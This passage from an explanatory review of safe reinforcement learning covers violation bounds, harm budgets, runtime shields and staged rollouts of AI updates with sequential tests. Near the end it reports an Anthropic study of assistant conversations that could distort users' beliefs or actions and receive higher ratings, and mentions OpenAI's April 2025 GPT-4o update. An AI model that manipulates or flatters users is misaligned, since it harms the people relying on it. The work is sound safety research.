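More recent work has relaxed the assumptions. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) reports that cancellation-free bounds no longer require Slater's condition when costs are random but their averages stay fixed. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) proves a √K bound for problems with too many states to list, provided that a limited set of features describes them. Its penalty adds up only the positive estimates of violation. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate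 Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) keeps total violation nearly constant, but its reward regret grows faster.

### When the constraints keep changing

All the algorithms in the table run in a fixed environment, so they have a best policy to converge to. A system in real use may not have one. Roads become icy and users change their habits, so an action that was safe last month may be unsafe now.

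Changing rewards alone can break the standard proof for Lagrangian methods. That proof compares the learner with one best policy for the whole run. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) explains that, if rewards vary, the comparison has to use a different best policy in each episode.

Changing constraints are harder still to handle. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if an adversary chooses the constraints, no algorithm can guarantee that regret and violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. Their result applies when regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the limit on average over the whole run.

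Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, get around this by letting the bound depend on how much the environment changes. Over T episodes, their regret and cancellation-free violation grow as

√T + C

C is the larger of two totals, one for costs and one for rewards. The cost total adds up, over every episode, how far the true expected costs are from the fixed set of costs that best matches the whole run. The reward total is calculated the same way.

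Even modest changes can make C the dominant term. Suppose one action's expected cost is 0.1 higher in 500,000 of a million episodes and nothing else changes. Then C is 50,000, while √T is 1,000. If the environment keeps changing this much, C grows in proportion to T, and the bound on the average violation no longer approaches zero as the run gets longer.

The designer may not know C in advance, so Stradi and colleagues also give a method that doesn't require it. It runs several copies of the basic algorithm, each assuming a different value of C, and learns which copy to follow. For a million episodes it needs about 20 copies. But it requires Slater's condition and a lower bound on the safety margin.

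The benchmark policy may itself be unsafe. With a harm limit of 25, a policy that does 0 units of harm in summer and 50 in winter meets the limit on average, so it can serve as the benchmark even though it is unsafe for half the year. Low regret against it is not evidence of safety. Stradi and colleagues don't let the learner's safe episodes cancel its violations, so any excess harm it does in winter still appears in their violation total. Some earlier work on changing environments used a benchmark that was safe in every episode, but let the learner's safe episodes cancel its unsafe ones.

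These bounds also get worse when only the rewards change. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) studies a simpler problem with one decision per round and aims for bounds that worsen only when the constraints change. Such bounds would help where goals change often but safety rules rarely do.

### Choosing among ready-made controllers

A learner that only chooses among existing controllers has an easier task than one that learns every movement. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) proves a bound for the easier task that does not let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. At the start of each episode, the algorithm observes the conditions, picks a controller and lets it run to the end.

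One of the two tests used a simulated drone that had to climb to one metre. Given the drone's starting state and payload, the algorithm chose one of six controllers. Fast controllers followed the target more closely but tended to overshoot it. The limit on average overshoot was 1.75 cm. In the other test, the algorithm chose one of eight heating and cooling schedules for a simulated building each day, trading energy use against discomfort.

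Earlier methods base the penalty weight on a running total of how far past costs were above or below the limit. Pandit and colleagues instead calculate a new weight in each episode from the current cost estimates. The weight is zero if the predicted cost is within the limit, and otherwise just large enough to bring the predicted cost down to the limit. As a result, safe episodes cannot offset a later unsafe one.

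Over 200,000 drone flights and 50,000 building days, the new algorithm's cancellation-free violation was six to nine times lower than that of two earlier methods. Much of the difference arose early. On the drone, the earlier methods took about 10,000 flights to settle and incurred more than half of their violation in that time, while the new algorithm settled within 1,000 flights. The earlier methods had lower regret at first because exceeding the limit improved their performance. By the end, the new algorithm had the lowest regret on the drone, at 57 compared with 88 and 94.

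The main version of the algorithm still allows a different kind of cancellation. It applies the limit to the average over all starting states and payloads, so flights with light payloads can offset overshoot on flights with heavy ones, which doesn't help someone standing near a heavily loaded drone. Pandit and colleagues also prove a bound for a version that applies the limit in every situation separately, but it requires each situation to have a strictly safe choice.

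### What a bound guarantees in practice

All these rates are "sublinear", meaning that the total grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode then approaches zero, but the bound on the total keeps growing. The table shows this for two of the rates, assuming for simplicity that all other factors equal 1:

| Episodes | √K: total | √K: average | K^(13/14): total | K^(13/14): average |
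|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 5,180 | 0.52 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.001 | 373,000 | 0.37 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 26.8 million | 0.27 |

Halving the average per episode takes 4 times as many episodes at the √K rate and 16,384 times as many at the K^(13/14) rate. Both rates are sublinear, but the second is of little use to anyone who needs a system to become safe soon.

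A cancellation-free bound also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes, as both papers by Müller and colleagues point out. If the total is at most V, then at most V/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. In the alternating example, V is 1,000 and each unsafe episode exceeds the limit by 20, so there can be at most 50 unsafe episodes, which is the actual number. A signed total of 0 does not limit this number. Cancellation-free bounds therefore have the advantage of ruling out a learner that breaks a limit by a fixed amount in half its episodes forever.

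The factors that a rate leaves out can matter more than the rate itself. For a problem with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and at most N possible next states after any action, the 2023 bound by Müller and colleagues grows as

√(NSAH⁴K) + S²AH³

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps per episode, 10 possible next states and a cost of at most 1 per step, the second term is 10 trillion, if the constants and logarithms left out of the published rate are treated as 1. No learner can exceed a total cost of 100 per episode, so the bound is no tighter than that limit until about 100 billion episodes have passed.

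Pandit and colleagues give their constants, so it is possible to test their bound more exactly. With N now standing for the number of controllers, their theorem is:

violation ≤ δR + 4E

R = 2√(NK(U_r + Λ²U_c)) + (1 + Λ)√(2K ln(1/ζ))

E = √(K(2U_c + 2 ln(1/ζ)))

Here δ is the safety margin, Λ = 2/δ is the largest penalty weight, and ζ sets the chance that the bound fails. U_r and U_c depend on how well the algorithm predicts performance and cost. The drone test had 6 controllers and 200,000 flights, with δ = 0.0667 and Λ = 30. Setting ζ to 0.01 makes the bound hold with at least 95 per cent probability. In the most favourable case, the predictions are perfect from the start, and U_r and U_c both equal 2 ln(100), or about 9.2.

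With these numbers, δR is about 16,100 and 4E about 9,400, so the total violation is at most about 25,500. The paper scales costs so that the largest possible is 1, and its figures imply that one unit is about 19.6 cm of overshoot. It also reports that a policy that ignored the limit altogether would overshoot by about 2.0 cm on average. The bound therefore compares as follows:

| | Total violation over 200,000 flights | Average excess per flight |
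|---|---:|---:|
| Largest possible | 182,000 | 17.9 cm |
| Theorem, with perfect predictions | 25,500 | 2.5 cm |
| Policy that ignores the limit | 2,500 | 0.25 cm |

The theorem limits the violation to about 14 per cent of the largest possible. But that limit is still ten times the violation of a policy that ignores safety, so the theorem alone can't show that the algorithm is safer than using no safety method.

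The algorithm does much better than this in experiments. In shorter runs of 20,000 flights, the average overshoot ended at about 1.755 cm, 0.005 cm above the limit, although that average lets low flights offset high ones. Pandit and colleagues chose the amount of exploration by testing different values, because the theorem's formula depends on prediction errors that are unknown in advance. The theorem's bound eventually becomes informative because it grows as √K, while the violation of a policy that ignores safety grows in proportion to K. With the same settings and perfect predictions, the bound falls below that policy's total violation after about 20 million flights.

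## Learning within a fixed allowance of violations

A violation total that grows as √K will exceed any number if learning lasts long enough. A harm budget is stricter because it sets a limit in advance on total violations or harmful events over a stated period. The strictest budget allows no violations. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* starts from this requirement for physical systems, whose controllers have to meet safety constraints both during and after learning.

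*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that a learner can stay within a fixed budget of violations while its reward regret grows only as √K over K episodes. If the designer can supply a safe policy, the learner need never break the limit. If the designer knows only that such a policy exists, total violation can stay below a constant regardless of the number of episodes.

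### Starting from a safe policy

Let c₀ be the expected cost per episode of the policy that the designer supplies, which must be below the threshold d. The difference, d − c₀, is the gap. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. After each episode, the learner updates its estimates of what each action costs and what it leads to.
2. It adds a penalty to each estimated cost. The penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried that action in that situation. With high probability, the resulting pessimistic cost of a policy is never below its true cost.
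3. The learner uses only the safe policy until the pessimistic cost of that policy falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d.
4. From then on, it may use any policy whose pessimistic cost is at most d. It picks the one with the highest optimistic reward, which includes a bonus for actions it has rarely tried.

The safe policy can fail the learner's test at first. The learner has the policy's overall cost but not the cost of each action, so early penalties alone can push the estimated cost above the threshold. As data accumulate, policies close to the safe one pass the test, and then policies further away. The bonus for rare actions is necessary because the cost penalty makes the learner less likely to try them.

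If the designer doesn't know c₀, the learner can first estimate it by running the safe policy repeatedly. But the learner still needs that policy. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) explains that a learner that knows nothing about its environment may break the limit as soon as it explores.

A guarantee of "zero violation" still permits harm up to the threshold in every episode, and like the bounds on cancellation-free violation, it covers only expected cost. With a limit of half a bump per evening, a restaurant robot that never violates the constraint may still bump into 500 people over 1,000 evenings. A designer who wants no more than 100 bumps on average over those evenings has to set the threshold at 0.1 and start with a policy that averages fewer than 0.1 bumps per evening.

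### How a pessimistic estimate excludes a shortcut and later admits it

Suppose that each evening the robot chooses between a slow route along the wall and a shortcut past the bar. The cost is 1 if it bumps into anyone and 0 otherwise, and the threshold is 0.2. The slow route has a known average cost of 0.1. The shortcut's true average cost is 0.15, which is also within the threshold, but the robot has never tried it. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar one-step problem to introduce its method.

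Let the pessimistic cost of the shortcut be its observed bump rate plus 1/√n, up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of evenings on the shortcut. With no data the pessimistic cost is 1, so the robot can't adopt the shortcut as its regular route. It can, however, choose between the routes at random. If p is the probability of taking the shortcut, the rule is:

0.1 × (1 − p) + pessimistic cost × p ≤ 0.2

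At first, p can be at most 0.11, or about one evening in nine. Those evenings provide the evidence that lets the robot use the shortcut more. If the observed bump rate is 0.15 throughout, the limit on p rises like this:

| Evenings on the shortcut | Pessimistic cost | Highest permitted p |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A robot that takes the shortcut as often as the rule allows needs about 590 evenings to reach the last row, and spends about 190 of them on the slow route. If the shortcut lets it deliver 20 more dishes an evening, its caution means about 3,800 fewer dishes delivered. The robot's expected cost never exceeds the threshold.

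The gap determines how many evenings the robot spends on the slow route. If the slow route's cost were 0.15, the gap would be half as large and the number of evenings would double to about 380.

### When the designer has no safe policy

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm needs the value of c₀ but not a policy that achieves it. It is a primal-dual method that also tightens the threshold, by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k in episode k. Without these margins, estimation errors could make total violation grow as √K over K episodes. The margins also add up to a multiple of √K, which is large enough to cancel that growth and keep total violation below a constant.

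The constant can be very large even in a small problem. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and a gap of 1, the bound allows for the worst possible violation in each of the first 40 million episodes, if constant factors and logarithms are treated as 1. The total is also signed, so episodes under the limit can offset violations in others, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm breaks the limit in its early episodes. A harm budget needs a total without this offsetting, and Zuo and colleagues later proved a nearly constant bound on one.

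### The price of never breaking the limit

For both of Liu and colleagues' algorithms, the main term of the regret bound is proportional to √K divided by the gap. The zero-violation algorithm starts by using the safe policy, and for gaps below 1, the bound on the length of this period grows with the inverse square of the gap, as in Müller and colleagues' 2023 method.

In practice the initial period can last for the whole run. With H steps and S states, the cost penalty is

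(1 + HS) × √(Z/n)

where Z is a logarithmic factor. In the small problem above, with a million episodes and 99 per cent confidence, this is about 548/√n. Even an action that the learner has tried in every episode still carries a penalty of 0.55 per step, or 5.5 per episode. The learner can move beyond the safe policy only if the penalty per episode is less than half the gap, and the gap can't be more than 10. It would therefore still be using the safe policy after a million episodes. It would never break the limit, but it would learn nothing that it could use.

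Bura and colleagues found much the same when they implemented the algorithm, which kept returning to the safe policy for long stretches while regret grew in proportion to the number of episodes. Their own algorithm also uses optimistic estimates of where actions lead, which encourages exploration and lowers the regret bound by a factor of √S. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, lower it by a further factor of √H. They compared their algorithm with Bura and colleagues' over 200,000 episodes of a problem with only three states. Neither algorithm broke the limit, and the newer one had lower regret. But the cost penalty in the newer algorithm's proof has a term with a constant of 10,000, so the better rate may not help in small problems.

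Some of this regret is unavoidable. Kitamura and colleagues cite a proof that, in simple one-step problems, regret must grow at least as fast as the inverse square of the gap. It is not known whether the √K term must also be divided by the gap. Their own algorithm handles problems with too many states to list, and the number of times it uses the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K.

The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* needs about H²/gap² times as many episodes to find a nearly optimal policy with no violation as to find one that may have a small violation, where H is the number of steps per episode. With ten steps per episode, that is 100 times as many for a gap of 1 and 400 times as many for a gap of 0.5.

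### Turning a budget into a limit on each action

All these algorithms choose a policy for a whole episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, instead turns a cumulative budget into a limit on each action. The method is a "shield", a separate program that checks every action before the system carries it out. If B is the budget for an episode of T steps and C is the cost so far, the limit at step t is:

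limit = (B − C) ÷ (T − t) × g

The first part divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. The factor g, between 0 and 1, lowers the limit when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy proposes an action whose predicted cost is above the limit, the shield replaces it with the action that has the lowest predicted risk.

The shield guarantees that every action stays within its limit, provided that it can accurately predict how much of the allowance each action will use and always has a fallback action that meets the limit. The total then stays within B, because no step can use more than an equal share of what is left.

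If every action stays within the limit, the budget part of the formula can never fall, although Tomashevskiy describes the limit as tightening when costs accumulate. A step that uses its full share leaves the same share for each later step, and a step that uses less leaves more. With a budget of 10 over 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1. After 90 steps without cost it is 1, and if the car continues to incur no cost, the last step may use the entire 10. The limit becomes stricter only because of the traffic factor or an action that costs more than the shield predicted.

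This approach works for costs that vary by degree, such as how close a car comes to other vehicles. It does not work for counts of events. With Safety Gym's threshold of 25 unsafe steps per episode and no traffic factor, the limit would start at 0.025 and block every unsafe step for the first 975 steps, then permit 25 in a row. A designer could instead use the probability of an unsafe event as the cost, but then the budget would limit only the expected number of events.

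Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks. In highway merging, it reduced the average collision rate from 0.1119 to 0.0120. Across all four tasks, the rate fell from 0.0822 to 0.0069, or by 92 per cent. The merging results vary a lot with how much the traffic changes:

| Change in traffic | Collision rate without shield | With shield |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.1000 | 0.0005 |
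| Mild | 0.1231 | 0.0084 |
| Average | 0.1992 | 0.0191 |
| High | 0.0254 | 0.0198 |

When traffic changed most, the shield reduced collisions by 22 per cent, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The reduction was small mainly because the unshielded car did unusually well there, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also doesn't report how much reward the car lost because of the shield or what share of the budget it used. The shielded and unshielded cars ran the same trained policy, and the budget restarted with each episode, so the test didn't measure harm during learning.

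The companion paper, Tomashevskiy's *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026), builds the same conversion into a procedure that can keep updating the policy. It forecasts traffic conditions and lowers the limit if they are likely to change faster than the system can adapt. In highway merging under strong changes, the averages over 30 runs were:

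| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| No safety limits | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed limits | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive limits | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97 per cent of the violations. Adaptive limits removed two thirds of the rest but reduced reward by 8 per cent. The system received the traffic conditions from the simulator, whereas a real car would have to infer them. Tomashevskiy also counted violations over an evaluation period rather than all of training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) reports training and deployment collisions separately, and both are needed to test a harm budget.

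### What a harm budget requires outside simulation

An operator would first need a safe system to start from. For a chat service, this might be the previous version, or a rule that passes risky requests to a person. Its violations have to be clearly below the limit, because a system that already uses the whole allowance leaves no room for learning. It can also become less safe as the world changes. *Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025) develops a zero-violation method for constraints that change slowly, but a sudden change could make the starting system unsafe before anyone notices.

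The operator would also need to learn of harm promptly. In simulation, the harm from every step is measured immediately, while people may report harm weeks later or never. Suppose a service causes two harmful events a day and reports arrive after 30 days. When the hundredth report arrives, another 60 events have already happened. To stay within an allowance of 100 events, the operator has to stop the service after 40 reports, or after 20 if people report only half of the events.

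Someone has to decide in advance what happens when the budget runs out. Tomashevskiy's guarantee assumes that a fallback action always exists, and once the budget is spent, that action must do no harm. A car halfway through a merge may not have such an option. A chat service could stop a rollout and return to its previous version, but that version causes some harm too. The rule has to specify whether harm from the fallback counts, and whether the operator must switch the service off if no fallback is safe enough. It also has to prevent each new version from getting a new budget, because an allowance of 100 events per version permits 2,000 events over 20 versions.

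The hardest requirement to meet is having someone entitled to set the allowance. Liu and colleagues treat the threshold as given, as does the rest of this literature. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) present a method that lets a designer fix in advance how far each of several costs may exceed its threshold, but a tighter bound on one cost means looser bounds on reward regret and on the other costs. The choice isn't purely technical, because limiting one harm can move harm onto different people. A developer who gains from faster learning has a conflict of interest in making that choice alone. A regulator or another independent body should approve the allowance after hearing from the people who will bear the risk, and the developer shouldn't be able to raise it once learning has begun.

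### Does a budget license harm?

One objection to harm budgets is that they turn harm into an entitlement. A learner that maximises reward under a limit will indeed use the whole allowance whenever doing so earns more reward, and the shield's formula carries unused allowance forward. A company could treat its budget the same way. A limit on total harm also does not account for who suffers the harm or whether they agreed to the risk.

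Defenders of budgets can reply that a system with no stated limit already has unlimited permission to do harm. Assistant A, from the first section, caused 640 of its 1,270 serious failures in its first week. If the operator had set a budget of 200 serious failures and detected each one immediately, it would have had to withdraw A on the third day. If the safer assistant B had then taken over, the total would have been about 320.

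This reply is right that with a fixed limit, someone has to count the failures, and learning must stop when the count reaches the limit. But the reply holds only if the limit is low enough to matter. Under a budget of 1,500, A could have continued for all seven weeks, and its record would have had official approval. The reply also doesn't justify the first 200 failures.

On balance, a stated allowance is better than an unstated one for minor or reversible harms, as long as the operator must also keep harm as far below the limit as practicable. The objection to allowances is stronger for severe and irreversible harms. No system should be allowed a set number of deaths while it learns, and if a developer can't rule out such harm, the system should learn in simulation or under direct human control.

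## Staged rollouts: how many people are harmed before a bad update is stopped

A harm budget works only if someone counts harm while people are using the system. Online services mostly do this through staged rollouts, in which a developer gives an update to a few users first and to more users later. A bad update therefore reaches few people before the developer stops it, but the developer finds out that it is bad mainly by seeing it harm them.

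### The usual steps

Before releasing an update, the developer can run it in shadow. The new version answers real requests, but users see only the old version's replies. The OpenAI forecasts described in the first section are a form of shadow running that uses about 1.3 million past conversations. For types of banned content whose rate later changed substantially, Williams and colleagues predicted the direction of the change correctly 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent using tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

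Shadow running exposes no users to the update, but it can miss problems. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the rarest behavior the method can detect at about one case in 200,000 messages. The method also generates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how a user would react. Agents are harder to test this way because an agent with live tools could leak data or damage files during the test. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses.

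The next step is a canary test, an A/B test in which only a small share of users gets the update and a control group keeps the old version. Both groups experience the same news events and holidays, so a difference between them is probably due to the update. A comparison with last month's figures would be much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates typically varied more during one model's time in service than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the models' instructions may explain part of that.

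Canary tests detect large changes in common events quickly. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe a faulty Netflix update that stopped some videos from playing. Their test detected the fault in 11 seconds, while Netflix's earlier method would have needed 30 minutes or more. They also warn against comparing only averages, because an update can leave the average delay unchanged while making the longest delays worse.

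If nothing alarming happens, the developer gives the update to a larger share of users, which reveals rarer harms and faults that appear only under heavy load. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends returning to the old version automatically in response to warning signs such as a burst of data-leak alerts or an unusual pattern of tool use.

At full release, no control group remains unless the developer keeps a holdout, a few users who don't get the update for a month or more. Without a holdout, the developer can only watch for changes over time, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends.

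Rolling back to the old version ends new exposure but doesn't undo what has already happened. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that if an update has altered an agent's memory, the developer may have to restore the memory too. It also advises developers to identify, before the update goes live, which effects outside the agent would be irreversible.

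### How many harms it takes to detect a doubling

Suppose a chat service causes a certain harm once in 10,000 conversations, and an update doubles that rate. The developer gives the update to one group and compares it with a control group of the same size. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the doubling. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of conversations needed in each group is:

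n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p₀ + p₁) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

This comes to about 185,000. On average the control group suffers 18.5 harms and the test group 37, so the test leads to about 18.5 extra harms. The test still has a one in five chance of missing the doubling.

For a harm that occurs once in a million conversations, each group needs 18.5 million conversations, but the number of extra harms is again 18.5. Nearly all the evidence comes from the harms themselves, and harmless conversations add very little. If the update multiplies the rate by k, the original rate cancels out:

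extra harms = 6.18 × (k + 1) ÷ (k − 1)

The formula also shows that small increases cost more harm to detect than large ones. For a harm that starts at one in 10,000:

| Increase in the harm rate | Conversations per group | Extra harms |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 per cent | 13 million | 130 |
| 50 per cent | 620,000 | 31 |
| Doubling | 185,000 | 18.5 |
| Tripling | 62,000 | 12 |

A smaller test group can reduce the harm done during the test, but the test takes longer. If a developer with 10 million conversations a week gives the update to half of all users, the test group reaches 185,000 conversations in about six hours. If it instead gives the update to 1 per cent and compares them with everyone else, the control group is so large that its harm rate is known almost exactly, and the test group needs only about 90,000 conversations. That takes six days but causes about 9 extra harms, half as many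 as when half of all users get the update.

The smaller share has a much bigger advantage if reports of harm are delayed. With a three-day delay, the update causes another 214 harms at the 50 per cent share before the developer can act, compared with 4 at the 1 per cent share.

### Looking early without more false alarms

These figures assume the developer looks at the results once, at the end. In practice, developers look repeatedly, hoping to stop a bad update sooner. Lindon and colleagues saw this at Netflix, where developers kept rerunning tests designed to be run only once.

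Each look at the data is another chance for a random difference to cause a false alarm. For an ordinary two-sided test with a 5 per cent error rate, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14 per cent, and ten raise it to about 19 per cent. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. The ordinary test raised far too many false alarms, while a test designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5 per cent. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) calls the results of such tests "always valid" because they hold whenever the user decides to stop.

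Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, give a sequential test that needs only the number of harms in each group. If the groups are the same size and the update changes nothing, the next harm is equally likely to come from either. Let a be the number of harms in the test group and b the number in the control group. In its simplest form, which starts by treating every possible split between the groups as equally plausible, the test calculates:

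evidence = 2^(a+b) × a! × b! ÷ (a + b + 1)!

The evidence starts at 1, and the developer stops the test when the evidence reaches 20. If the update makes no difference, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent no matter how often the developer checks the evidence.

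In the example, 185,000 conversations per group give about 37 harms against 18, and the evidence is only about 4. The evidence passes 20 after 300,000 conversations per group, with 60 harms against 30. So 30 extra harms occur before this test detects a doubling, more than with the single look.

A developer who mainly wants to catch doublings can use an older method, Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. Each harm in the test group multiplies the evidence by 4/3, and each harm in the control group multiplies it by 2/3. The table shows how many extra harms each approach costs when the counts follow their expected proportions:

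| Harm rate multiplied by | One look after 185,000 conversations | Lindon and Malek's test | Wald's test, set for a doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 18.5 | 30 | 18 |
| 3 | 37 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 167 | 10 | 11 |

Early stopping matters most when the update is very bad. If harm rises tenfold, waiting for the planned end leads to 167 extra harms, and either sequential test prevents more than 90 per cent of them. Wald's test does well throughout the table, but it can miss smaller increases. If the harm rate rises by less than about 41 per cent, the evidence tends to shrink over time and may never reach 20. Lindon and Malek's test will eventually detect any lasting difference.

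### LinkedIn's rule for widening a release

Companies also need a rule for when to move from one share to the next. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, published the one used at LinkedIn, which was then running more than 5,000 experiments a year. Staff had chosen their own steps, and an average experiment went through four shares at about six days each. Xu and colleagues wanted to speed this up without taking too much risk. They define the risk of giving an update to a share q of users as:

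R(q) = |δ| × g(r) × h(q)

Here δ is the relative change in a metric among affected users, and r is the share of traffic the update affects. The functions g(r) and h(q) equal r and q, but each has a minimum value, so a terrible update counts as risky even if it reaches few people. The staff responsible for each metric set τ, the most damage to the whole service they would accept in a day.

The permitted shares are 1, 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent. Each day a sequential test estimates whether R(q) is within the tolerance for each share, and the system moves to the largest share that passes. If none passes, the system does not widen the release. If the evidence is unclear, the system waits, but after seven days without a decision it widens the release anyway. The experiment stays at 50 per cent, where the comparison is most precise, for at least a week.

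Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and an update that affects everyone doubles a harm (δ = 1). Leaving aside the minimum values, the rule allows a share of 5 per cent but not 10. The tolerance limits the daily damage but not the total, so with 10 million conversations a week and a starting rate of one in 10,000, the update would cause 50 extra harms every week it stayed at 5 per cent.

Several of LinkedIn's choices favour speed, which may suit a change to a web page but not a serious harm:

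- **Errors.** The settings allow up to a 20 per cent chance of judging a risky share tolerable, but only a 1 per cent chance of judging a tolerable share too risky. Xu and colleagues accept this because LinkedIn has other ways to identify bad experiments quickly.
- **The seven-day default.** A week at 1 per cent gives 100,000 conversations. With a control group of the same size, even an ordinary 5 per cent test would miss a doubling about 43 per cent of the time. The release could then widen just because the harm was too rare to measure.
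- **Many metrics.** With over a hundred metrics, the system can widen a release when 80 per cent of them look tolerable and none looks clearly intolerable. An unresolved result on a severe harm could be outvoted by good results on page views.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on data from 484 past experiments. The rule brought 71 per cent of them to the 50 per cent share in a median of 12 days, about half the time they had actually taken. This test measured speed and the consistency of the recommendations, but not how many users had a worse experience.

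They make a good case against assuming that a small share is always safer. An update that cuts revenue by 1 per cent may go undetected for two weeks when 10 per cent of users have it, which costs more than two days at 50 per cent. A small share protects users only if it is large enough to give a clear result, or if the developer ends the test when it isn't.

### Newer limits for safety metrics

*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the daily tolerance with one budget for the whole rollout. The developer chooses a maximum total harm and the probability of staying within it. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the remaining budget and finds the largest test group whose harm is unlikely to exceed it.

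For example, a developer might set a budget of 20 extra harms and want a 95 per cent chance of staying within it over five stages. Each stage gets a 1 per cent risk of exceeding the budget. If the developer does not know whether the update will help or hurt, and expects a change of around one harm per 10,000 conversations in either direction, the formula allows about 77,000 conversations in the first stage. Halving the size of the expected change raises this to about 137,000. A developer who is too confident that the change will be small can therefore expose too many people in the first stage, before any data can correct the mistake. The budget also counts the net effect, so benefits to some users can offset harm to others, as with the signed totals in the section on regret bounds.

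Another approach is to reverse the burden of proof. A guardrail metric is one that an update isn't meant to improve but must not make worse. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends two tests for each guardrail metric. In the first, the update passes only if the data rule out a deterioration larger than a set margin. The second checks for any deterioration at all, in case the margin was set too wide.

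Showing that an update is safe takes far more data than detecting a very large increase in harm. To rule out a 20 per cent increase in a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, each group needs about 3.1 million conversations, if the update doesn't change the rate of harm and the developer wants an 80 per cent chance of passing it. With 1 per cent of users in each group, that would take 31 weeks. Seeing no increase in the first week at 1 per cent is therefore evidence against a very large increase in harm, but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

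### Harms that the count misses

Some harms appear only after the test has ended. The AI company Anthropic examined 1.5 million conversations with its assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for cases where the assistant might seriously distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about 1 in 6,000 had severe potential to distort their actions. Some users regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Anthropic could not confirm harm from single conversations, because most of the consequences come later and outside the conversation.

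User ratings can mislead in such cases. In a separate sample of rated conversations, Anthropic found that users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more positively than usual. Ratings fell below normal only when users seemed to have acted on distorted values or advice, while users who had acted on false beliefs still gave positive ratings. A rollout judged on ratings could therefore favour the more harmful version. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed this danger. A long holdout helps with delayed harm only if the developer follows up with both groups.

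Many harms never enter the logs. If users report only one harm in ten, the developer still needs the same number of reports to detect a doubling, so the update causes 185 extra harms during the test instead of 18.5. Automatic detectors find more harms but also flag harmless conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that at such rates even a very accurate detector may flag more harmless cases than real ones. Suppose a detector catches every harm but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. Each group then needs 1.4 million conversations, and the update causes 142 extra harms during the test. Checking the flagged conversations by hand could prevent most of these extra harms.

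A detector that favours the new version is worse, because more data won't correct it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* reports simulations of a simple adoption rule with an over-optimistic evaluator. At the highest level of bias, 2,997 of 3,000 runs were harmful, whether the sample size was 5,000 or 80,000.

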